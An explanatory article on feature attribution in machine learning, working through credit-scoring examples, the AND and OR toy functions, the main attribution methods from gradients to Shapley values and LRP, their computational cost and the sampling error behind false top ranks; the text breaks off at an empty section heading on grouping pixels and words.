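# Feature attribution in high-dimensional models and what it can show about individual features

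## What it means to attribute a decision to a feature

Feature attribution techniques in machine learning divide a single output of a model among the inputs that went into it. If a bank's model refuses a loan, for example, an attribution method assigns one number to the applicant's income, another to her debts, and so on. Lenders can use these numbers to write the refusal letter. Radiologists can use attribution to check whether a diagnosis is based on the relevant tissue, and engineers can use it to look for signs that a model has learned something it should not have. These techniques are part of explainable AI, which also includes explanations by example, by rule and by counterfactual ("with a slightly higher income you would have passed").

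Here, a *model* is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns a number, its *output*. Each entry in the list is a *feature*, such as an income, the brightness of a pixel, or a word in a prompt after software has converted it to numbers. When a model chooses among several classes, people usually explain the score of one class at a time. The *baseline* is the input, or collection of inputs, used for comparison. An *attribution* is the number a method gives to one feature for its part in the difference between the actual output and the baseline output. Every method of this kind needs a baseline, even if its users never see it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the methods, lists common baselines: a row of zeros, the population average, samples from the training data, or something tailored to the input, such as a blurred copy of an image or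 a paraphrase of a sentence.

### A credit score worked by hand

Take an invented lender that scores applicants on three features, each on a scale from 0 to 100:

score = 0.5 × income + 0.3 × repayment history − 0.2 × debt

The average applicant has an income of 50, a repayment history of 70 and a debt of 40, and so scores 25 + 21 − 8 = 38. One applicant has an income of 44, a repayment history of 80 and a debt of 70, and so scores 22 + 24 − 14 = 32. The pass mark is 40, so the lender turns her down.

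She scores 32, six points below the average applicant's 38. Because the rule is a weighted sum, each feature's share of that gap is its weight × (value − baseline value). Income gives 0.5 × (44 − 50) = −3, repayment history gives 0.3 × (80 − 70) = +3, and debt gives −0.2 × (70 − 40) = −6. The three shares sum to −6, the full gap. The attributions add up to the output minus the baseline output, and this property is called completeness.

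Attribution is fairly uncontroversial on a linear model like this one. Replacing the applicant's debt with the average debt, with everything else unchanged, raises her score from 32 to 38, so removing the feature gives the same six points as the formula. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that several popular methods, including occlusion (replace one feature and record the change) and gradient × input (multiply the slope by the value), return weight × value on a linear model with a baseline of zero. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives the formula with the average as baseline for Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, provided the calculation varies each feature independently of the others.

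The baseline is still a choice, and it can change the answer. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit has to give specific reasons. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's commentary on that duty, a lender with a scoring system may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of either all applicants or those who passed at or slightly above the minimum score. Suppose the people who only just pass average 56, 80 and 60 on the three features.

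| Feature | Weight | Applicant | Average of all applicants | Attribution against all applicants | Average of those who just passed | Attribution against those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.5 | 44 | 50 | −3 | 56 | −6 |
| Repayment history | 0.3 | 80 | 70 | +3 | 80 | 0 |
| Debt | −0.2 | 70 | 40 | −6 | 60 | −2 |
| Score | | 32 | 38 | −6 | 40 | −8 |

The main reason for the refusal is debt if the applicant is compared with all applicants, but income if she is compared with those who just passed. The commentary allows a letter giving either reason, and both are correct, since debt explains why she scores below the typical applicant and income explains why she missed the cutoff. A refused applicant probably cares more about the cutoff, but the scoring rule doesn't determine which comparison to use.

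### One applicant and all applicants

A *local* explanation covers a single decision, while a *global* one describes how the model behaves in general. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) formally define a global attribution as one that depends only on the model and a local attribution as one that also depends on the input. For linear regression, *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) takes a feature's weight as its global attribution and the weight times the feature's value as its local attribution.

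A feature's weight in the general rule and its contribution to one person's result can rank differently. Debt has the smallest weight in the lender's rule, but it was the largest item in the applicant's comparison with the average because her debt was so far from the norm. FICO, the company behind the most widely used American credit scores, provides both kinds of information. Its general breakdown gives payment history about 35% of the score, amounts owed 30%, length of credit history 15%, and credit mix and new credit 10% each. Each consumer also receives "score factors", ranked by how much they affected that person's score. Someone who has never missed a payment but has borrowed up to the limit on every card should expect amounts owed near the top of their list, regardless of the general percentages.

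People often average local attributions over many cases to describe how a model uses its features overall. But when the baseline is the population average, the lender's attributions for income average to exactly zero, because applicants above the mean cancel those below it. People usually average the absolute values instead, which ranks the features sensibly but loses the direction of each attribution.

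### Three questions about one feature

"How important was income?" can mean at least three things.

- *Sensitivity*: how much would the output change if income changed slightly?
- *Attribution*: how much of this output, compared with the baseline, is due to income?
- *Association*: does income have anything to do with the true outcome, here whether the borrower repays?

Researchers have not kept the different meanings of attribution distinct. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) lists the meanings that work on image models had given to a pixel's "contribution": sensitivity, relevance, local influence, Shapley values and filter activations.

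One reason the confusion persists, I suspect many statisticians would agree, is that in the simplest case it does no harm.

Suppose the lender fitted its weights to past loans by least squares, and the three features were statistically independent. Each weight then equals the feature's covariance with repayment divided by the feature's variance. The weight is the sensitivity, and multiplying it by the applicant's distance from the average gives the attribution. The weight is zero only when the feature has no linear association with repayment. The weight and the applicant's distance from the average are therefore enough to answer all three questions.

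Sensitivity and attribution can diverge when the model is slightly nonlinear. Suppose the lender stops awarding extra points for income above 80. For an applicant with an income of 90, a small raise or cut doesn't change the score, so the sensitivity is zero. But her income still earns her 0.5 × (80 − 50) = 15 points more than the average applicant's. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) gives another example, the function sin(x₁) + cos(x₂) at the point (0, 0). The slope is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so the output is sensitive only to x₁. But the output is 0 + 1 = 1, and all of it comes from x₂. This attribution is relative to a state in which both terms are zero, such as the baseline x₁ = 0, x₂ = π/2. The two measures also have different units, since sensitivity is in points of score per unit of income and attribution is in points of score.

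The gap also appears in trained networks. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a textbook model of chaotic motion with three variables, and compared explanation methods at 500 points. The sensitivity scores were almost uncorrelated (−0.08 to 0.02) with scores from methods that weight the model's response by the input's value and set the baseline implicitly. Ignoring the scores' signs raised the correlations to at most 0.35. This is one toy system, but the network had only three inputs and predicted almost perfectly (R² = 0.9999), so neither a large number of features nor a poor fit can explain the disagreement.

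Features that act jointly cause a different difficulty. Suppose the score is income × repayment history ÷ 100. The average applicant, with 50 and 70, scores 35, and an applicant with 60 and 80 scores 48, a gain of 13. Raising income alone from the average adds 7, and raising repayment history alone adds 5. The remaining point exists only because both features rose together, and the arithmetic does not determine how to divide it between them. Attribution methods differ in how they divide it. This joint effect is called an *interaction*. It comes from how the model uses its inputs and, as *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) stresses, does not depend on whether those inputs are correlated. The same paper calls the linear definition of attribution canonical and notes that nonlinear functions need a new one.

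When inputs are correlated, a feature can receive a large attribution without being associated with the target, even in a linear model. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a short example in which a model predicts s from two features, x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where d is a disturbance. The perfect model is x₁ − x₂. Its weights of 1 and −1 make the two features look equally important, even though x₂ contains no information about s. Haufe and colleagues give a medical example. A disease may depend on blood pressure and not on age, but normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model uses age to correct the reading. Age then receives a substantial attribution even though it is useless as a predictor on its own. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

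Researchers disagree about what follows from this. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) counts a feature as important only if it has a real statistical dependence on the outcome. Haufe and colleagues argue that most intended uses of attributions, from checking a model against expert knowledge to scientific discovery, tacitly rely on this dependence. The requirement seems right as a rule for reading attributions, since a doctor who sees "age" highlighted will conclude that age is a risk factor. But it is too strict as a definition of attribution, because the model does subtract the age term, and entering a different age changes the output. Chen and colleagues argue that the right kind of attribution depends on its purpose. A refused borrower needs an account of the bank's model, while a biologist who fits a model to gene measurements from leukaemia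 patients cares about the disease and hardly at all about the model. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) describes a tool that estimates attributions from the data and predictions alone, without access to the model, so it can aim only at the biologist's kind of answer.

### The model's output and the world

Changing a feature may not change the outcome, even when the two are genuinely associated. Suppose the applicant with a score of 32 borrows privately from a cousin to pay off part of her recorded debt, which lowers that feature from 70 to 30. Her score rises by 0.2 × 40 = 8 points to 40, and she passes. The attribution was right about the model, and the advice "reduce your recorded debt" worked, but she still owes as much as before and is no better able to repay it.

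Haufe and colleagues point out that people who use explanations to recommend changes typically assume that the change will affect the real outcome as well as the prediction. They give the example of a symptom, which may be an excellent predictor of a condition even though treating it may not change the condition. The evidence usually covers only the prediction, as in an experiment by Chen and colleagues. They trained a model to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, ranked each applicant's features by attribution, and reset up to ten of them to the average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with attributions that credit only features the model uses than with attributions that spread credit over correlated features. This is good evidence about which changes lower an applicant's predicted risk, but it doesn't show which would make the applicant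 more likely to repay, because the experiment changed only the model's inputs.

Sarpong and Commey separate attribution from causal analysis, and add that most attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which studies rarely state. American credit rules do not require such assumptions. According to the CFPB commentary, a lender must disclose the actual reason for a refusal, such as "age of automobile", even if its relation to creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant. The lender must disclose what the scoring system did, but does not have to explain whether the system was right to do it.

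### From three inputs to 150,528

Anyone can check an attribution by hand when a model has three features and visible weights. *High-dimensional* models have too many inputs for that. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, because each pixel has three brightness values, and a prompt for a language model can run to thousands of words. An income field also means the same thing for every applicant, whereas the pixel in row 90, column 112 may show fur in one photograph and sky in the next. A reader would learn very little from a weight for that pixel across all images, so explanations of image models are mostly local, and people read them as heat maps over regions.

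Choosing a baseline is also harder in high dimensions. A loan applicant with average income, repayment history and debt could easily exist, but the average of ten thousand photographs is a grey blur, and it is unclear what an average prompt would be. Higgs and colleagues warn that the average state in high dimensions often never occurs, and that it may then be a poor reference for a model trained on realistic states.

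A decision can also be attributed to things other than input features. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes attribution to input features from attribution to training examples and to components inside the model, such as single neurons. A neural network computes many intermediate numbers between its input and its output, and an *internal feature* is a pattern among them that responds to something recognisable. Researchers extract these patterns with tools like sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite the internal activity as a small number of active features. Internal features are appealing because they can capture a meaning shared by different inputs. For example, "in arrears", "behind on her payments" and "owes three months' rent" share almost no words, so an attribution to input features scores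 them separately, but all three might activate one internal feature for missed payments. However, a researcher has to name an internal feature by looking at what activates it and guessing what it represents, whereas an input feature such as the income column in a loan file is already labelled.

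## How attribution scores are calculated

On a weighted sum, such as the lender's first scoring rule, the standard methods all assign a given feature the same share of the output. Their scores differ when features multiply each other or when the output levels off. Two small functions, both with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), are enough to show how.

- AND: f = x₁ · x₂
- OR: f = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

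A lender using an AND rule approves applicants who have both a steady job and a clean record, while one using an OR rule approves applicants who have a guarantor or collateral, and having both has no added effect.

| x₁, x₂ | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

In both cases the output rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so there is a total of 1 to divide between the two features. In the formulas below, x is the input, x′ is the baseline, n is the number of features and φᵢ is the attribution to feature i.

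### Gradients

The gradient is the slope of the output with respect to each feature, measured at the input:

φᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

Software gets all the slopes of a neural network from one backward pass, the same calculation that trains the network, so the method stays cheap even for an image with 150,528 inputs. A picture of the slopes, pixel by pixel, is a *saliency map*. To turn a slope into a share of the output, many people multiply it by the feature's value:

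φᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

This is gradient × input, and its implicit baseline is an input of all zeros.

For AND, the slope with respect to x₁ is x₂, and the slope with respect to x₂ is x₁. Both are 1 at the input, so both versions of the method give (1, 1), which adds up to twice the output. For OR, x₁ + x₂ is 2, which is past the point where the output stops rising, so both slopes are 0 and both versions give (0, 0).

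The OR result and the income above 80 that earned no extra points are both cases of *gradient saturation*, in which a feature has already had its full effect and the slope at the input has dropped to zero. The same problem arises when the curve is only nearly flat. Sarpong and Commey use 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1, where the output has risen by 0.993 from x = 0 but the slope is only 0.034.

Gradients can also jump when the input changes only slightly. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe a unit that outputs 0 until its input passes 10 and then outputs the excess over 10. At that point, gradient × input jumps from 0 to just over 10, although the output barely changes. SmoothGrad, a common remedy, averages the gradient over many copies of the input with random noise added. This softens the jumps, but it helps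 with saturation only if the noise is large enough to move some copies out of the flat region.

### Occlusion

Occlusion, which replaces one feature at a time, has the simplest formula:

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by x′ᵢ)

Occlusion needs no access to the model's internals, only one extra run per feature. On images, researchers usually slide a patch across the picture, because covering a single pixel rarely changes the model's output.

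Removing either feature from AND takes the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives (1, 1). Removing either feature from OR leaves the output at 1 because the other is still there, so occlusion gives (0, 0). Removing both from OR at once would show the full drop from 1 to 0, but this requires already knowing which features to pair.

The double counting seen with AND also occurs in less extreme cases, such as the lender's product rule. The applicant with an income of 60 and a repayment history of 80 scored 13 points above the average. Resetting only her income to the average lowers her score by 8 points, and resetting only her repayment history lowers it by 6. These drops add up to 14, not 13, because each includes the one point that the two features contribute jointly.

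### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed local interpretable model-agnostic explanations (LIME), a method that fits a simple model to the complicated one near a single input.

1. Split the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels, and give each part a switch zᵢ that is 1 (on) or 0 (off).
2. Make many copies of the input with random parts switched off. A switched-off word disappears, and a switched-off patch turns grey.
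3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, using exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
5. Fit a linear model g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ that makes the weighted sum of squared errors, Σ weight × (f(copy) − g(z))², as small as possible.

The coefficients φᵢ are the attributions. The original version also limits the explanation to K parts, which it chooses with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes small coefficients to zero. With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from 1,000 decision trees, and about ten minutes for an image network of the time. They also point out that turning patches on and off cannot explain every prediction, such as when a model labels sepia photographs "retro" and no patch is responsible.

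Suppose the copies are the four possible input combinations of AND or OR, all weighted equally. Each coefficient is then the average output with the feature on minus the average output with it off. For AND that is ½ − 0 = 0.5, and for OR it is 1 − ½ = 0.5, so LIME gives (0.5, 0.5) for both functions. The fitted models differ only in the constant φ₀, which is −0.25 for AND and +0.25 for OR, and a bar chart of the coefficients doesn't show it.

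Equal weights are a special case. With straight-line distance and a neighbourhood width of σ = 1, the corner (1, 1) has weight 1, the two mixed corners have weight 0.37 each, and (0, 0) has weight 0.14. The coefficients become 0.73 each for AND and 0.27 each for OR. As σ shrinks, the AND coefficients approach 1 and the OR coefficients approach 0, which are the occlusion results. As σ grows, both pairs return to 0.5. Two analysts who run LIME on the same decision with different neighbourhood widths could therefore get quite different impressions of a redundant feature.

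### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with saturation by measuring the slope all the way from the baseline to the input instead of only at the end:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ evaluated at x′ + α(x − x′) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, all features move together in a straight line from their baseline values to their actual ones. In practice, the software takes m evenly spaced points on the line, averages the output's slope with respect to feature i over them, and multiplies that average by the change in the feature's value. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5% of the exact integral, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking that the attributions add up to the change in output, and adding points if they do not.

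On AND, the line passes through the points (α, α), where the slope with respect to x₁ is α. This slope averages 0.5 as α goes from 0 to 1, so the attributions are (0.5, 0.5). On OR, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line, until x₁ + x₂ reaches 1, and 0 for the second half. The average is again 0.5, so the attributions are the same. On the saturated curve 1 − e^(−5x), the attribution equals the full change in output, 0.993.

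Over a very short stretch of the line, the output changes by the sum, over all features, of slope × movement. Adding up all these terms along the line gives the total change, f(x) − f(x′), and adding up one feature's terms gives its attribution, so the attributions sum to the total change. This is also true of any curved path from baseline to input, but different paths divide the total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal attributions to two features with interchangeable roles and equal values. Economists were already using the same formula, called Aumann–Shapley pricing, to divide the cost of a shared project among its participants.

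### Shapley values

The Shapley value also comes from the theory of how to share costs and gains. Switching the features from their baseline values to their actual values, one at a time, can change the model's output at each step. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in output when that feature is switched, taken over all possible orders.

The two features in AND can be added in two orders. In each order, the first feature adds 0 and the second adds 1. Each feature comes second in one of the two orders, so each scores 0.5. In OR, the first feature adds 1 and the second adds 0, so each again scores 0.5. Under the lender's product rule, income adds 7 points if it goes first and 8 if it goes second, so it receives the average, 7.5. Repayment history adds 5 or 6, so it receives 5.5. The two scores sum to 13, with the joint point split equally between them. Integrated gradients also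 give 7.5 and 5.5.

For n features, the formula groups together the orders that have the same features ahead of i:

φᵢ = Σ over every set S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the output when the features in S have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. Filling in the missing features another way can change the result. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. An exact calculation needs the output for all 2ⁿ sets, which is feasible for three features but not for all the pixels in a photograph.

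Four axioms single out this rule.

- *Efficiency*: the attributions add up to v(all features) − v(no features).
- *Symmetry*: two features that add the same amount to every set receive the same attribution.
- *Dummy*: a feature that never changes the output receives zero.
- *Linearity*: if one game is a weighted sum of two others, so are its attributions.

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only one rule satisfies all four axioms. Sarpong and Commey sketch the proof, which begins with simple games that have value 1 when every member of some group is present and 0 otherwise. The dummy axiom gives non-members 0, and symmetry and efficiency require the members to share the 1 equally. Every other game is a weighted sum of these simple games, so linearity determines its shares too. AND is a simple game with a group of two, so each feature receives ½. OR has value 1 for x₁, plus 1 for x₂, minus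 1 when both are present, so each feature receives 1 − ½ = ½.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought this result to machine learning under the name SHAP. They show that for explanations of the form φ₀ + Σφᵢzᵢ, the same linear model of on/off features that LIME fits, Shapley values are the only attributions with three properties. *Local accuracy* means the explanation reproduces the model's output at the input. *Missingness* means an absent feature gets an attribution of zero. *Consistency* means that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its attribution does not fall. Recent work, such as *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025), still states the guarantee in this form.

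Consistency is the least obvious of the three, and a method can fail it even when its scores add up correctly. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) gives the example of Saabas values, an older method for decision trees that credits each feature with the change in the prediction as the input moves down the tree. These scores reflect a single order of the features rather than an average over all orders, so an engineer could make a model rely more on income and see income's attribution go down.

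Lundberg and Lee also found the weights that make LIME's regression return Shapley values. For a copy with k of its n features switched on, the weight is

(n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from n. The weight is infinite when all features are off or all are on, which forces the fitted model to match the baseline output and the actual output exactly. This is Kernel SHAP. On AND and OR it sets φ₀ = 0 and φ₁ + φ₂ = 1, and the best fit to the two mixed corners is then 0.5 each. Equal weights happen to give the same answer for two features, but not for three. When the output is 1 only if all three features are on, equally weighted LIME gives each feature 0.25, a total of 0.75, while the Shapley value is a third each.

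Integrated gradients have much the same properties as the Shapley value but are a separate method, even though the Shapley value is unique. The uniqueness proof covers only the outputs with each feature fully on or fully off, and integrated gradients use the values in between. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two on min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Changing either feature alone leaves the output at 0, so the Shapley values are 0.5 each. Along the straight line from baseline to input, x₁ is always the smaller of the two and alone determines the output, so integrated gradients give (1, 0). The researchers call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective", which seems fair. If a score is the lower of two ratings, one can reasonably credit both ratings because both had to rise, or only the lower one because it was always the one holding the score back.

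### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, works backwards through a neural network. It starts with the output score, now called *relevance*, and each neuron hands its relevance down to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the activation of neuron i times the weight of its connection to neuron j. If a neuron has relevance 10 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to its sum, the inputs receive 7.5 and 2.5. Total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, and one backward pass computes all the scores. The division becomes unstable when the contributions nearly cancel, so practical versions add a small constant to the denominator or give positive contributions extra weight.

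*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) showed that the basic rule reduces to gradient × input in networks with activation functions made of straight segments, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Shrikumar and colleagues represent the OR function as such a network, where gradient × input gives both features zero. All the relevance goes to the network's constant terms, which a heat map of the input does not show. Their own method, DeepLIFT, propagates differences from a baseline instead of raw activations, and it gives each feature 0.5 on OR.

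LRP and DeepLIFT can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues construct such a pair, ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)), which differ in where they subtract 1 but have equal outputs for every input. At (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), DeepLIFT's standard rule for ReLU gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first network and (2, −1) for the second. Integrated gradients give (1.5, −0.5) for both. The pair is a counterexample to a claim by Sarpong and Commey, who at one point list LRP and DeepLIFT as independent of the implementation under their standard rules.

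Transformers, the networks behind current language models, need additional rules. In the *attention* step, a transformer mixes information from different words using weights it computes from those same words, so it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, as in the AND problem. Gradient × input counts the product twice, whereas a rule that gives half of the relevance to each factor produces (0.5, 0.5). Sarpong and Commey describe a version of LRP for transformers that carries the score back through the attention steps and the ordinary layers between them, and preserves the total at each layer.

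### Completeness and linearity

Completeness is another name for the efficiency axiom. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says this property gives meaning to the size and sign of an attribution. It lets an analyst add attributions together and report the sum as a share of the total. For instance, in a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given target, Sundararajan and colleagues found that pairs of bonded atoms accounted for 46% of one molecule's score and all other pairs for −3%.

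If a lender's final score is 0.7 of one model's score plus 0.3 of another's, linearity requires each feature's attribution to be 0.7 of its attribution in the first model plus 0.3 of its attribution in the second. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives voting among models as the natural use of this property.

| Method | AND | OR | Complete? | Linear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
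| Gradient × input | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | Only on linear models with a zero baseline | Yes |
| Occlusion | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | No | Yes |
| LIME, equal weights | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | Not in general | Yes, if it keeps all features |
| Integrated gradients | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley values | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | Yes | Yes |
| LRP, basic rule | Depends on the rule for products | (0, 0) | Only if constant terms count | Yes |

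LIME's entry for linearity has a condition because LIME may select a different set of K parts for each model, and the attributions then don't combine linearly.

Any method that examines only the immediate surroundings of the input can miss features that matter, as the OR column shows. An applicant with both a guarantor and collateral passes the OR lender's test, and gradients and occlusion indicate that neither mattered, yet the lender would refuse her application if she dropped both. Such redundancy is common in high-dimensional inputs. A photograph of a dog contains thousands of pixels of fur, and a hostile review may contain six hostile words, any one of which would be enough for the classifier to label it hostile.

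Integrated gradients and Shapley values do credit redundant features, but they cannot distinguish "both are needed" from "either is enough". For the applicant, losing one of her two qualifications disqualifies her under AND but makes no difference under OR. More computation will not help, because the two features play identical roles and their scores must sum to 1, so any method that is complete and treats them equally must give (0.5, 0.5) in both cases. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* illustrates the general problem with a model of bicycle rentals. If the effect of wind depends on the temperature, individual attributions to wind and temperature will not reveal this, but separate scores for pairs of features can. A check that takes less computation is to run occlusion alongside a complete method. If the complete method gives (0.5, 0.5), occlusion scores of (1, 1) indicate AND, and scores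 of (0, 0) indicate OR. This check is conclusive with two features, but with hundreds it gives only a hint.

### Methods in current use

Practitioners today mostly use the methods above, adapted to the type of data. Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey lists the preferred methods for each type, based on expert judgement rather than a count of users. Their literature search ended in April 2025.

TreeSHAP is the first choice for tabular data because it uses the structure of decision trees to calculate exact Shapley values quickly. Large collections of trees are still a standard model for credit and similar records, so TreeSHAP meets much of the practical demand. Kernel SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients are used for other tabular models. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* applies integrated gradients, first to single features and then to pairs, in a model of Taipei house prices with six inputs,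 such as the age of the house and the distance to the nearest metro station.

The survey's longest list of methods is for image models. Grad-CAM is the usual choice for a coarse map of the relevant region. It works on the last grids of activations in a convolutional network (one that scans an image with small filters). It averages the gradient of the class score over each grid, uses that average as the grid's weight, adds up the weighted grids and keeps only the positive part. The result shows roughly where the evidence lies, but it does not divide the score among pixels. For pixel-level attributions, the survey lists integrated gradients, LRP, DeepLIFT and expected gradients, a variant of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines. When gradients are unavailable, RISE scores thousands of randomly masked copies of the image and gives each pixel the average score of the copies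 in which it is visible.

For text classifiers, the survey lists integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, LRP for transformers and attention rollout. Words can't vary continuously, so integrated gradients works on each word's *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network, and adds up the attributions of those numbers to get the word's attribution. Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how much each word contributes to the final layer. It is easy to compute, but it is weak evidence about what determined the output, because very different attention weights can produce almost the same prediction.

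For large language models that write free text, Sarpong and Commey name no preferred method and call attribution an open problem. Every method here explains a single number. For a generated answer, that number might be the probability of one chosen word, but the same prompt can produce a different answer on the next run. Gradients take a lot of computation in the largest models, and it is unclear whether the features should be word fragments, whole words, passages or entire documents.

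## What happens when there are thousands of features

The number of subsets in the Shapley formula doubles with each added feature. For 20 features there are about a million, which a small model can process in minutes. A text of 1,000 words has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets, or about 10³⁰¹, and no computer will ever run a model that many times. Calculating the value for a single word takes just as many runs, because the formula for one of n features has 2ⁿ⁻¹ terms (Morales, 2025, *SHAP Values through General Fourier Representations*) and each term compares two outputs.

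### Models that allow exact values

Some models, such as the lender's weighted sum, have enough structure that their Shapley values can be calculated without listing the subsets. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that, when the features are statistically independent, calculating a model's Shapley values is as hard as calculating its average output. The other models with such a shortcut are therefore those whose average output is easy to calculate. The Shapley values sum to the output minus the average output, so subtracting their sum from the output gives the average. To get the Shapley values from averages, the researchers calculate the average repeatedly under shifted probabilities and solve a set of linear equations. The number of repetitions grows only in proportion to the number of features.

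A decision tree's average output is easy to calculate. Every input ends at exactly one leaf, so the average is the sum over leaves of each leaf's value times the probability of reaching it. A tree with 100 leaves needs 100 terms, whether the data have ten columns or ten thousand. If a model sums the scores of 1,000 trees, its average output is the sum of the trees' averages. TreeSHAP is fast because it uses this kind of structure.

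Shapley values are hard to calculate even for logistic regression, a simple model that takes a weighted sum and passes it through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that the calculation is *#P-hard*, meaning at least as hard as counting every solution to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. All known methods for such problems take exponentially growing time in the worst case. The proof starts from one such problem, counting the ways to split a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. A steep enough logistic curve is close to 1 when one particular group has the larger sum and close to 0 otherwise, so one can calculate the number of ties from its average over all splits. Shapley values are hard to calculate for neural networks with S-shaped activations for the same reason, since each neuron is a logistic regression.

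A lender that uses logistic regression can avoid the problem by explaining the weighted sum before the logistic curve converts it to a probability. The attributions are then exact and quick to compute, but they are in log-odds, which few applicants would understand.

Correlated features make the calculation harder still. The original definition of SHAP sets the output for a subset of features to the model's average output over cases that match the applicant on those features. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that when those cases come from the training data, computing exact SHAP values is #P-hard even for decision trees. They conclude that TreeSHAP, as its inventors first described it, does not calculate these values correctly, and that no repair could make it both exact and fast unless #P-hard problems turn out to have fast solutions.

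Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) clear up much of the confusion in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*. TreeSHAP and Kernel SHAP usually calculate a different version, which fills in the missing features from other records, whether or not those records match on the remaining features. This version can be calculated exactly and quickly for single trees and for collections of trees that add their scores. It is hard to calculate for collections that vote on a class, because a majority vote can't be split into a separate calculation for each tree the way a sum can. The researchers prove that for neural networks, the calculation is hard even with a single fixed baseline.

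All these results concern exact answers in the worst case. They leave room for good approximations, and for neural networks practitioners have little else.

### Sampling error and false top ranks

A Shapley value is an average over feature orders, so an analyst can estimate it from a random sample of orders. For each order, she switches the features on one at a time and records how much the output changes. With 1,000 features, one order takes about 1,000 model runs and gives one measurement per feature.

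Suppose 1,000 features share an output of 1, so the average attribution is 0.001, and a feature's measured contribution varies across random feature orders with a standard deviation of 0.05. Averaging over m orders gives an estimate with a standard error of 0.05/√m. Reducing that error to 0.0001, a tenth of the average attribution, takes 250,000 orders, or about 250 million model runs.

If she stops earlier, the top of her ranking may be noise. Among 1,000 features with a true attribution of zero, the highest estimate will be about 3.2 standard errors above zero on average, because it is the highest of 1,000 random draws.

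| Sampled orders | Model runs | Standard error | Expected highest estimate among 1,000 features with a true value of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 0.0016 | 0.0051 |
| 10,000 | 10 million | 0.0005 | 0.0016 |
| 250,000 | 250 million | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |

After a million runs, chance would make the highest-scoring of these features appear to have five times the average attribution. About 50 of the 1,000 would pass the usual test for one feature, an estimate more than two standard errors from zero. To keep the chance of any false discovery near 5%, the analyst would need to require about four standard errors. She can also repeat the sampling with new random orders and see which features stay at the top.

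The danger is smaller when a few features dominate, because a word with an attribution of 0.2 will stand out after far fewer runs. A feature that never changes the output gets exactly zero from every sampled order, so the features wrongly ranked at the top in this example are ones whose effects are positive in some orders and negative in others. Regression methods such as LIME and Kernel SHAP, however, can assign part of the error to features that the model being explained ignores when their linear model fits imperfectly.

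### Grouping pixels and words

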